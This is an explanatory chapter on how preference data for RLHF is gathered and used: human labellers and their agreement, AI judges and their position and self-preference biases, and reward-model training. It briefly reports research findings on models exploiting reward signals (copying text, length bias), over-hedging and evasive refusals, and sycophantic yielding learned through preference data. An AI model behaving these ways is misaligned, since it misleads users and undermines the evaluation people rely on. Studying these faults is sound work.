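Good qualities can conflict, so the instructions have to rank them. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks in the final evaluations. Contractors could therefore prefer a useful but slightly inaccurate response when labelling training data, but rank it lower in the evaluation. For borderline cases in the evaluation, they were told to ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

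Instructions to judges can also have side effects. InstructGPT's contractors were told to reward responses that admitted uncertainty. When someone asked the finished model what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction contributed to such hedging.

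At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues gave crowd workers much looser instructions, mostly letting them decide what "helpful" meant. They hoped that a larger, more varied dataset would make up for less checking. They read samples of the workers' writing to choose whom to keep, expecting that good writers would also judge well.

The way the responses appear on the screen matters too. Lambert lists a "prefix bias", in which the opening of a response influences the choice too much. Stiennon and colleagues had judges write down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the original post. This revealed ambiguities that a judge who had already read the post might have missed.

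The judge then records a choice, and developers have several ways to set this up:

- **A forced choice** always produces a winner, but the judge may be guessing when the responses are equally good.
- **A tie** is more accurate in that case, but it gives the reward model no winner to learn from.
- **A graded scale** also records how strong the preference is. Lambert describes a five-point version with a tie in the middle and an eight-point version without one.

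Even when judges grade their preferences on a scale, developers often train only on which response the judge preferred. Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight. Stiennon and colleagues, who used a nine-point confidence scale, found that doubtful choices improved the reward model less than confident ones did, but that including them was still better than leaving them out.

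### How InstructGPT's contractors ranked responses

OpenAI hired its roughly 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates took a four-part screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked responses, wrote answers to sensitive prompts, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own answers on the first two parts and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the third, though they didn't apply these cutoffs strictly. The test therefore selected people who tended to agree with the researchers.

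For each prompt, a contractor saw four to nine responses. They scored each one from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction. Then they ranked all the responses from best to worst, and the interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality.

A ranking of K responses contains K × (K − 1) / 2 pairs, since each response pairs with K − 1 others and the division by 2 removes duplicates. Four responses give 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs, and nine give 9 × 8 / 2 = 36. Across 33,207 prompts, that makes between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Ranking also saves a lot of reading, because a judge who ranks nine responses reads the prompt once and each response at least once, while 36 separate comparisons would show the judge 72 responses.

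A contractor's ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but these contain less information than 36 separate judgments would. If the contractor ranks A above B and B above C, the ranking implies that A beats C. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways without ties, so such a ranking contains at most about 18.5 bits of information, compared with up to 36 bits for 36 separate yes-or-no judgments. The contractor's taste, or a misreading of the prompt, can also affect all 36 pairs.

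When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting the training comparisons too closely and doing worse on new ones. In a ranking of nine, each response belongs to eight pairs, so training could adjust the reward model on the same text eight times. The team fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one ranking in the same batch and using them in a single update. The reward model then processed each response only once, instead of once for every pair. The loss also averages over the pairs in each ranking, so a ranking of nine doesn't count six times as much as a ranking of four.

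### What the agreement rates mean

Developers usually measure the quality of their data by how often two people make the same choice.

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Type of choice | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with one another | Best of four | About 60% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with judges | Best of four | 46% on Reddit summaries, 38% on cheerful stories |
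| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with one another | Better of two | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with judges | Better of two | 77% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with judges | Better of two | About 63% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Training judges with one another | Ranking | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Judges who supplied no training data, with one another | Ranking | 77.3% |

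People choosing at random would agree 25% of the time on the best of four and 50% of the time on the better of two, so the first two rows aren't directly comparable with the rest.

In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, judges agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The margins of error are 2 and 4 points, so the difference could be chance. Both figures cover only comparisons between summaries from one small supervised model, and they exclude cases where either person had no preference. Over the whole training set, judges agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time and with one another 72% of the time.

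InstructGPT used a screening test to choose the judges who supplied its training data. A second group of judges, who supplied no training data, had not taken the test, yet they agreed with one another more often than the training judges did. Unless the second group had easier comparisons, the test doesn't seem to explain the level of agreement.

Two judges could agree on 72% of comparisons in two different ways. In the first, each judge independently picks the better response 83% of the time, so they agree in 0.83² + 0.17² = 72% of cases. In the second, all judges agree on 44% of comparisons and choose at random on the other 56%, which also gives 72%. If three judges vote, the majority in the first case is right 92% of the time and agrees with a fourth judge 78% of the time. In the second case, voting doesn't help, and agreement with a fourth judge stays at 72%.

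Stiennon and colleagues had enough repeated comparisons to check whether judges' disagreement comes from individual slips. Taking the majority of three judges raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, close to what such slips would produce. Researchers who had discussed the comparisons with one another agreed about 95% of the time, though discussion can also make people conform. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from individual slips, which average out over a large dataset.

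Some comparisons depend on what the judge values. Stiennon and colleagues singled out a difficult one between two summaries of a post by a bride-to-be who had no mother in her life and dreaded shopping for a wedding dress. The first summary covered more of her worries but added a doubt she hadn't expressed. The second was accurate but left out most of the story. Four judges chose the first and three chose the second.

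Despite the benefit of voting, both OpenAI teams usually collected only one judgment per comparison. With a fixed budget, collecting three would cut the number of comparisons to a third. Single judgments may not work for complex reasoning and coding. Song cites findings that people often disagree too much on these tasks for their choices to be a good training signal, which is one reason developers have turned to AI judges.

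### When judges checked for the wrong thing

Poor labelling can be hard to notice because the tuned model's win rates may look excellent. In the 2019 experiments, judges preferred the tuned model's summaries to those of a supervised model 97% of the time on Reddit posts and 80% on news articles. They preferred the tuned model's summaries to human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues found these last figures worrying and looked at what the model was doing. It had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source text, which made up 71% of its sentences on Reddit and 98% on news articles. Judges liked a program that just copied the first three sentences slightly more than they liked the tuned model.

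Copying helps accuracy because a copied sentence usually stays true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, the tuned model's were accurate in 26 cases on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised model. The instructions told judges to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues didn't think these instructions explained why judges also preferred copied text to human-written summaries. They concluded that the judges had been assessing something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. Judges can work faster if they rely on checking whether a sentence appears in the original.

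This was harder to catch because judgments went almost straight into training while the model was still changing. By the time the team identified a poor judge, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. A final evaluation by the same pool of judges couldn't reveal the problem, because they applied the same mistaken standard.

Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier project, made two main changes. They collected comparisons in large batches between rounds of training, which left time to check them. They also worked closely with the judges:

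- The researchers did many comparisons themselves before writing the instructions.
- New judges went through paid training, in which they saw the researchers' choices and reasons for some comparisons.
- The team paid by the hour, so judges had no reason to rush.
- Each judge got 10–20% of their comparisons from a shared pool, which let the team measure agreement and discuss differences.
- Most batches included the same kind of comparison between a supervised model and human-written summaries, so the team could see if the judges' standards were drifting.

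The team let the weakest judges go, but removing the comparisons of those with lower agreement didn't improve the reward model.

The copying largely went away. The larger tuned model's summaries overlapped with the original posts slightly less than those of the supervised model it started from, and the smaller tuned model's overlapped slightly more. We can't attribute all of this to better labelling, because Stiennon and colleagues also used bigger models and always started from a supervised one. In the 2019 experiments, a model that started from supervised fine-tuning copied only 6% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries whole, even with the original judges.

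The earlier judges may also have had better reasons than it seemed. Stiennon and colleagues' judges shared the preference for copied news sentences, so the researchers looked at 143 choices between an article's first three sentences and its human-written summary. The judge had strongly preferred the copied sentences in 20 of them. In those 20 cases, thirteen of the human-written summaries left out a key point, and ten included information that wasn't in the article. The researchers decided that the judges had been reasonable. A surprising preference can therefore mean that the judges are taking a shortcut or that the researchers' standard is wrong, and researchers have to read individual cases carefully to tell which.

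Even close supervision of judges misses some kinds of error, and lighter supervision misses more. Anthropic told its crowd workers that lying isn't helpful, but they often preferred replies with broken web links that they could have checked by clicking.

### What human comparisons cost

The best-documented collections are several years old. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Bai and colleagues collected about 162,000 comparisons of chat replies, 44,000 of them from attempts to provoke harmful answers. Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, including HelpSteer3-Preference, as the largest of the recent datasets released for training models. He says that as of 2026 no open model has come with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them.

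Most developers who want new comparisons buy them from specialist companies. In Lambert's example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, comparisons arrive in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer and the company use the first weeks to refine the instructions, and the buyer can expect to throw away more of the early batches than of the later ones. The buyer also needs a working training pipeline from the start, or it can't tell whether the comparisons are improving the model until most of the money is spent. Lambert thinks that millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a finished model, and that this expense leads many new teams to use AI judges instead.

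## Using AI models as judges

A developer can replace the contractors with a language model without changing the rest of the procedure. The policy still writes two responses to a prompt, a judge picks one, and the record has the same form. The judge can be a larger model, a model from another company, or even a copy of the model being trained. Researchers call this version of RLHF reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

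### How a model gives a verdict

The judge receives its instructions, the conversation and both responses in a single prompt. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022), this prompt began with the conversation, followed by a principle, the responses as options (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". Under one principle, the judge had to decide which response was less harmful and pick the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say.

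The prompt ends where an answer would begin, so the judge's next token is its verdict. The developer can let the judge write and then search its output for a letter, or read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly, which also shows the judge's confidence. Suppose option A is "It's Canberra" and option B is "It's Sydney", and the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.54 and "B" 0.06. The other 0.40 is spread over tokens that aren't answers. Dividing each option's probability by their sum, 0.60, gives 0.9 for Canberra and 0.1 for Sydney.

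The order of the options can change the result. Here are invented figures for a judge that leans towards whatever comes first:

| Order | Probability of "A" | Probability of "B" | Verdict | Probability for Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra first | 0.9 | 0.1 | Canberra | 0.9 |
| Sydney first | 0.6 | 0.4 | Sydney | 0.4 |
| Average of both | | | Canberra | 0.65 |

If the developer had kept only the letters, the judge would have answered "A" both times and the result would be a tie. Averaging the probabilities breaks the tie. The reason is easiest to see in log odds, the logarithm of one probability divided by the other. Canberra's log odds are 2.20 when it comes first and −0.41 when it comes second. The midpoint, 0.90, is the judge's preference on content, and position adds or subtracts 1.30. As long as position has an equally large effect in both orders, the average probability favors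 the response that the judge would have picked without that effect. The average, 0.65, understates the judge's confidence, since log odds of 0.90 correspond to a probability of 0.71.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues measured position bias in three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model by showing each pair of summaries in both orders. The largest model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, the middle one in 21% and the smallest in 56%. When this happened, the largest nearly always chose the first summary, but the other two nearly always chose the second, so a developer can't assume that every judge favors the first option. Lee and colleagues averaged the results from both orders, which doubles the number of model calls.

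With otherwise basic instructions, asking the judge to write out its reasons before giving a verdict raised its agreement with people on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%. With detailed instructions, adding eight examples of good judging lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

Writing out reasons also pushes the judge's probabilities too close to 0% or 100%, because the judge usually names the winner in its reasons and then repeats it with near certainty. Bai and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so a 99% probability counted as 60%. Without the limit, the tuned models learned to give more extreme responses.

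### Constitutional AI

The experiments that established AI judging date from 2022 and 2023 and used models that are now several generations old. Bai and colleagues wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They started with 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. A model had written about three quarters of these prompts. A model trained to be helpful but not harmless answered each prompt, criticised its answer against a randomly chosen principle, and revised it. The team then ran SFT on the revisions and ordinary helpful responses.

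The resulting model then wrote two responses to each prompt, and a separate model judged which was less harmful, again using one of 16 principles drawn at random. This gave 182,831 AI comparisons. The team mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and trained one reward model on both, so people still supplied over 40% of the comparisons.

Crowd workers found the finished model less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels of harm. But the test wasn't quite even, because the people who supplied the older labels had simply chosen the more harmless reply, which probably rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". The people who evaluated the new models were told to prefer a reply that explained its objection. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better instructions, which could have helped human judges too.

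The experiment gives a good reason to write the instructions down as principles. With too much training, the model became preachy and told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most of the provocative prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the responses seemed to improve. With human judges, they would have had to collect a new set of comparisons to make the same change.

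### Human feedback against AI feedback

Bai and colleagues didn't directly compare how effective human and AI feedback are, so Lee and colleagues did. Their judge was the largest PaLM 2 model, and the policy was a much smaller one. They trained one reward model on existing human comparisons and another on the AI judge's comparisons, then tuned a policy against each and had people evaluate the results.

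| Human evaluators' verdict | Policy from human feedback | Policy from AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred its summary to the SFT model's | 73% | 71% |
| Preferred its helpful reply to the SFT model's | 64% | 63% |
| Rated its reply harmless (SFT model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the policy trained with AI feedback to the one trained with human feedback 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful replies, with no clear preference overall. The researchers noticed that the human-feedback policy sometimes invented details in its summaries, such as an age the post never mentioned, while the AI-feedback policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences. They found no significant difference in a blind check of 70 examples.

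The judge's verdicts matched people's choices at best 78% of the time on summaries, 69% on helpfulness and 72% on harmlessness. Lee and colleagues compared the 78% with the 73–77% agreement among people in the same data. That comparison favors the judge, because the researchers had kept only the summary pairs on which people felt highly confident.

A judge can be useful even if it often disagrees with people. The smallest PaLM 2 matched people on only 62.7% of summary comparisons, and without averaging over both orders of the summaries, it would have chosen by position more often than by content. Even so, evaluators preferred the policy trained on its verdicts to the SFT model 68% of the time. Many of its mistakes were probably close to random, and random mistakes partly cancel over thousands of comparisons, so the mistakes a judge makes consistently do the most damage.

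### Scores and rubrics

AI judges can also give scores, which people find hard to do consistently. For *UltraFeedback* (2023), a dataset widely used for open models, GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt, giving each response a separate score for several aspects of quality. GPT-4 saw all four at once, so it could compare them and its standards were less likely to drift. A reward model trained only on this data agreed with human choices 66.8% of the time on average across four test sets. When the researchers combined UltraFeedback with other public data, the scores for separate aspects improved accuracy more than a single overall score did.

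A developer can skip the reward model if the judge produces scores. Lee and colleagues had their judge rate each new response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. For example, if the probabilities are 0.5 for 7, 0.3 for 8 and 0.2 for 9, the score is 7.7. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those of a policy trained through a reward model, when both methods used the same small judge. One likely reason is that the judge evaluates each new response directly, while a reward model gets out of date. The drawback is that the judge has to run throughout training.

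*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the Allen Institute for AI's family of fully open models, describes a recent system of this kind. For general chat, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B scores each response between 0 and 1. It is given the prompt and the response, plus the known answer unless the prompt is open-ended.

A rubric lists for the judge what a good response must do. For the question about Australia, it might award six points for naming Canberra, three for answering directly and one for leaving out irrelevant detail. "It's Canberra" would score 10, "It's Sydney" 4 and "Good question" perhaps 1. The person who writes the rubric decides how much accuracy matters compared with directness, so the judge doesn't have to. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers a program can't check. DeepSeek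 uses them this way in its 2026 models.

A rubric can only reward what its author thought to include. If this rubric's author had believed that Sydney was Australia's capital, the judge would have graded every response against that wrong answer.

### Pairs without a verdict

Developers can also label preference pairs without judging each one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, had a larger and a smaller model from the same family answer each prompt, and always labeled the larger model's response as the better one. They then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model.

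Geng and colleagues tested this on the data recipe for Tülu 3, which used 271,000 prompts, responses from strong models and scores from GPT-4o that cost about $10,000. They kept the prompts, dropped the scores and replaced the strong models' responses with ones from Qwen 2.5 models of 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. The SFT model they started from averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Training on the original preference data raised this to 63.0, and training on the new pairs raised it to 63.4. When they had GPT-4o judge the new pairs, it chose the larger model's response, as the size rule does, 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's choices raised the average to 62.9.

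The 3-billion-parameter model was no better overall than the model in training, so imitation alone can't explain the gain. Geng and colleagues argue that the policy learns from the difference, or delta, between the two responses. In their example, a model wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Preference tuning on pairs in which the preferred response had three headings and the other had two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. A policy can therefore go well beyond the better response in a pair, even when the difference between the responses has nothing to do with quality.

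For the Olmo 3 models that write out their reasoning, the Allen Institute built pairs for 200,000 prompts, with preferred responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. The usual approach of collecting responses from many models was less practical because few models made their reasoning public. More SFT on Qwen3 32B's responses made the Olmo model worse, but training on the pairs helped. The 32B model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 66.2 to 70.7, and a coding score rose from 75.8 to 81.9, though its score on a test of precise instruction following fell from 83.9 to 80.6.

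Assuming that the bigger model gives the better response can mislabel some pairs, but these errors act as noise and seem to do little harm. Pairing two very strong models is riskier. Geng and colleagues tested 21 pairings of Qwen 2.5 models, and two left the tuned model worse than before. Both took their preferred responses from the 72B model and their rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. Geng and colleagues suspect that training had lowered the probability of responses that were much better than the policy's own.

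A more serious problem arises when the two models differ consistently in something other than quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how much a harmless habit gives away. Suppose the stronger model uses headings in a share p of its responses and the weaker model in a share q. Someone who looked only at headings, and guessed when both responses had them or neither did, would identify the preferred response with accuracy

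½ + ½ × |p − q|

If the stronger model uses headings 80% of the time and the weaker one 30%, picking the response with headings, and guessing when both or neither has them, identifies the stronger model's response 75% of the time. Adding prompts doesn't change this, because the same two models write every pair. Overall averages can hide such a difference. A model might use more headings than its partner in mathematics and fewer in coding, and the policy can learn both patterns even if they cancel on average. When many models supply the responses and a judge picks the winners, the model with more headings sometimes loses, which weakens the link between headings and winning.

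Curci and colleagues tuned a small Olmo 2 model on the original preference data, which used responses from many models and an AI judge, and its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points. When they used data from single pairs of models without a judge, the score fell by 0.1 points on average. Using more models to write the responses, still without a judge, recovered part of the difference for most of the policies they tried. It's not obvious why Geng and colleagues were so much more successful. The two teams tuned different models on different prompts, and the method may suit some policies better than others.

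Preference tuning can pass differences in behaviour to the policy even when nobody can find them in the text. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, told models that their correct answers to factual questions were wrong. The 7B Olmo 3 chat model gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. About half of its preference data came from the same two Qwen3 models, and the larger one gave up correct answers 22.5 times as often as the smaller. The other half came from a pool of 23 models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

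Blank and colleagues retrained the model on each half. The judged pairs produced less than half of the increase, while the unjudged pairs alone raised the rate to 35%. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the unjudged pairs lowered it to 0.6%. Yet only 11 examples in the dataset had a user correcting the model on a fact, and none of the preferred responses in them wrongly accepted the correction. Reading the data before training wouldn't have revealed the problem, but testing the two source models for unwanted habits would have given a warning.

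### Faults that averaging doesn't fix

Song cites a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues in which models favoured responses from their own model family. A Qwen judge, for example, may prefer a Qwen response to an equally good Llama response because its style is familiar. Swapping the order won't help, because the style moves with the response. The usual remedy is to use a judge from another family. AI judges also tend to favour longer responses.

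An AI judge can reinforce a confident wrong answer if it has learned the same mistake. Suppose a judge compares two answers to a question about Australia's capital and gives "It's Canberra" a probability of 0.2 against "It's Sydney", whichever comes first. Averaging the two orders still gives 0.2, so every comparison on this question trains the policy towards Sydney. Asking the judge for written reasons may only produce a convincing argument for the wrong city.

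A vote among several AI judges can help if their mistakes differ. But models trained on much the same web pages may share misconceptions, in which case a panel is hardly better than one judge. Showing the judge a reliable reference answer addresses shared misconceptions more directly, and Olmo 3 does this where such an answer is available.

### When to use people

AI judges are much cheaper than human labellers. Lee and colleagues estimated that a comparison cost $0.06 at GPT-4's 2023 prices, including the second run with the order swapped, and that a human label cost more than ten times as much. At $0.06 each, the AI comparisons in *Constitutional AI* would have cost about $11,000. Tülu 3's judge cost roughly $10,000, or less than four cents per prompt. A team can also redo all the labelling whenever it changes the instructions, instead of waiting weeks for new batches from a labelling company.

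AI judges are also more consistent than people. A model with fixed settings will usually give the same verdict on the same pair. This matters less than it may seem, because people's slips mostly cancel out in a large dataset. But if a model always misjudges one kind of question, more comparisons only reinforce that error in the policy. When choosing a judge, whether its mistakes follow a pattern therefore matters more than how many it makes.

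For medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard, since a biased judge could seriously harm people. People also have to decide what the judge should value. Bai and colleagues chose their 16 principles informally for research and thought a wider group should write such principles in future. A team that trains a model with an AI judge needs people, or another independent check, for the final evaluation, because the same judge would give high scores to the errors it rewarded in training.

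Human judges often disagree about complex reasoning and code, and an AI judge with a reference answer may do better on these tasks. It makes sense to use AI judges for most comparisons and people for those where the AI is most likely to make the same mistake repeatedly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes recent methods that use a small set of good human labels to correct a large set of biased AI labels. Simply mixing the two may not be enough. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both kinds of label, people preferred the resulting summaries to the SFT model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

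## Training a reward model on the comparisons

During reinforcement learning, the policy generates far more responses than people could compare. Developers therefore use the comparisons they have to train a reward model, which can score any response, including ones no judge has read. A comparison records only which response the judge preferred, so training requires a rule that relates scores to preferences.

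### From scores to win rates

The usual rule comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. In their model, every response i has a strength pᵢ, a positive number, and a judge prefers i to j with probability

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A response three times as strong as its rival wins 75% of comparisons. A neural network's output can be negative, so the reward model produces a score r, and the strength is e to the power r. Substituting this and dividing top and bottom by the strength of i gives

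P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as i's score rises further above the other. Suppose a reward model gives "It's Canberra" a score of 2, "It's Sydney" 0 and "Good question" −1.

| Pair | Score difference | Predicted win rate of the first | Loss if the judge picks the first | Loss if the judge picks the second |
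|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra and Sydney | 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Canberra and Good question | 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Sydney and Good question | 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |

A score difference measures how reliably judges would choose one response over the other, not how much better that response is. If two responses differed only by a typo and every judge noticed it, their scores would be far apart.

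### The loss and its gradient

Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. As with text, the loss is minus a log probability, so for one comparison it is

loss = −log σ(r of the winner − r of the loser)

If both responses start with the same score, the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. When the Canberra response scores 2 and the Sydney response scores 0, the loss falls to about 0.13.

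Let P be the probability that the reward model gave to the judge's choice. The derivative of the loss is −(1 − P) for the winner's score and +(1 − P) for the loser's. A training step therefore pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down equally, and the push is stronger when P is lower. If the two scores were free numbers, both starting at 0, and the step size were 1, the first step would move Canberra to 0.5 and Sydney to −0.5. The next step would move each by 0.27, and once the scores differed by 2, a step would move each by only 0.12.

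In a real network, the same parameters produce both scores, so a training step on one comparison also changes the scores of other responses. This is how the reward model learns to score text that was never in a comparison. Features that raise both scores equally cancel out in the loss, so training acts on the features that distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones.

When every judge picks Canberra, the loss keeps falling as the difference between the scores grows, but it never reaches zero. If 88% of judges pick it, the average loss is lowest at a difference of 2, where the many small pushes towards Canberra cancel the few large ones towards Sydney. The average loss at that point is 0.37.

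Developers have tried several variations on this loss. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference when judges strongly preferred one response. With a margin of 3, the loss at scores of 2 and 0 would be 1.31 instead of 0.13, so training would keep pushing the scores apart. According to the RLHF Book, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as training scaled up. Another variation, used for the Starling models, assigns a probability to a complete ranking. It multiplies the chance that the top response beats all the others by the chance that the second beats the rest, and so on. For the ranking Canberra, Sydney, Good question, the probability is 0.84 × 0.73 = 0.62.

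None of these has clearly replaced the original loss. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 27B and found that all the versions with modified losses had lower average scores than the original. They caution that they compared only one series of models.

### A language model with one output

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. At each position in a text, a language model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, and its last layer turns this into one value for every token in its vocabulary. Developers replace that layer with one that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to produce a single number, the score.

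The model processes the prompt and the response together, and the new layer takes the hidden state at the final token, usually the stop token, as input. A language model processes text from left to right, so only the final token's hidden state can depend on the whole response. Stiennon and colleagues started from their supervised model and gave the new layer random weights.

To train on a comparison, the developers run the reward model once on each response and put the two scores into the loss. Because the model never processes the two responses together, it can't favour whichever comes first, as AI judges often do, but it also can't check one response against the other.

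The reward model can be much smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, because this saved a lot of compute and training at the larger size could be unstable. Most developers train for only one pass through the comparisons to avoid overfitting. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that this rule is too strict. Of the 18 best reward models from training runs with many different settings, eight were trained for two passes.

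For step-by-step reasoning, some developers train process reward models, which score each step instead of the finished response. Training them requires a label for every step, such as correct, neutral or incorrect, so comparisons of whole responses aren't enough.

### Why developers centre the scores

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change it. Scores of 5, 3 and 2 give the same predicted win rates as 2, 0 and −1. Doubling every score does change the predictions. It would raise Canberra's predicted win rate over Sydney from 88% to 98%, which would be too high if judges chose Canberra less often than that.

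Developers set the zero point of the reward model's scores after training. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that their contractors' demonstrations averaged zero, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same with the Reddit posters' summaries. If the demonstrations had averaged 3, subtracting 3 from every score would turn 5, 3 and 2 into 2, 0 and −1. A positive score then roughly means "better than a typical demonstration".

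Scores are only roughly comparable across prompts, because judges only compare responses to the same prompt. The reward model could add ten points to every response to prompts about Australia without changing its loss. A score of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore doesn't show that the first response is better, and subtracting the same number from all scores can't correct this.

### How often reward models agree with judges

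The simplest test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which it gives the judge's choice the higher score. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for contractors whose other choices had been in the training data and 69.6% for the new ones. The small drop suggests that the models had not just learned the habits of particular contractors. But OpenAI had hired all five groups for the same job, so the test is weak evidence of how well the models would predict the wider public's choices.

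These figures are better than they look, because the contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. A reward model might still exceed 72.6%, because it can learn what most judges would pick. If all the disagreement came from individual slips, a perfect reward model would match a judge on about 83% of comparisons. If it all came from comparisons on which judges choose at random, no reward model could do better than about 72%. The true limit is somewhere between these two percentages.

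A reward model's accuracy improves slowly with more data and larger models. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven sizes of reward model, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling the model's size added about 1.8. At that rate, gaining five points from data alone would take roughly 23 times as many comparisons.

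They also looked for what the reward models had learned:

- When someone had swapped the people's roles in a summary, so that the wrong person did everything, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.
- When judges made small edits to improve a summary, it scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time. A separate group of people preferred the edit 84.1% of the time.
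- When an improving edit also made the summary shorter, it scored the edit higher only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people.

The last result shows a bias towards length, which an overall accuracy figure wouldn't reveal. A policy can exploit such an error during training.

### Newer tests and better data

For a while, most developers compared reward models on RewardBench, a 2024 collection of pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. The best models soon scored above 90%, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, a higher RewardBench score correlated with worse results after RLHF. This may be partly because developers were tuning their models to the benchmark.

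Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder. Most of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users. In most categories, the reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A reward model that got 72% of pairs right would pass only about 38% of these tests if its errors were independent, so RewardBench 2 scores aren't comparable with InstructGPT's. The bad responses also contain definite faults, such as a wrong answer in mathematics, so judges have less room to disagree.

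The best model tested scored 84.1% overall. It scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers, but only 66.3% at checking whether answers followed precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". One category uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly favouring one right answer over another. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still uses the benchmark to test AI judges, but leaves out this category.

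That best model belongs to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which uses the plain Bradley-Terry loss and has at most 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues put their effort into the data instead. They gathered 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million, in two stages:

1. People checked a small set of pairs carefully, using search engines for facts and running code where needed. Language models labelled a larger set, with similar human-checked pairs as examples. The team trained a reward model on the larger set, tested it on the human-checked one, and looked for more pairs like those it got wrong. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.
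2. Reward models and language models then filtered and relabelled the remaining millions without further human work.

The 1.7-billion-parameter version averaged 75.2% across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model in the comparison, which has 70 billion parameters. Carefully prepared data can evidently make up for a large difference in model size.

Predicting what people like remains difficult. On a benchmark of real users' choices, that 70-billion-parameter model scored 64.2%, though it scored 95.1% on the original RewardBench. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Qwen3 scored 70.6%, about the same as InstructGPT's reward models scored in 2022 when predicting the choices of the project's own contractors. The tests differ, so the similar scores don't show a lack of progress. Part of the remaining error probably comes from people disagreeing with each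 other.

### Where the assumptions fail

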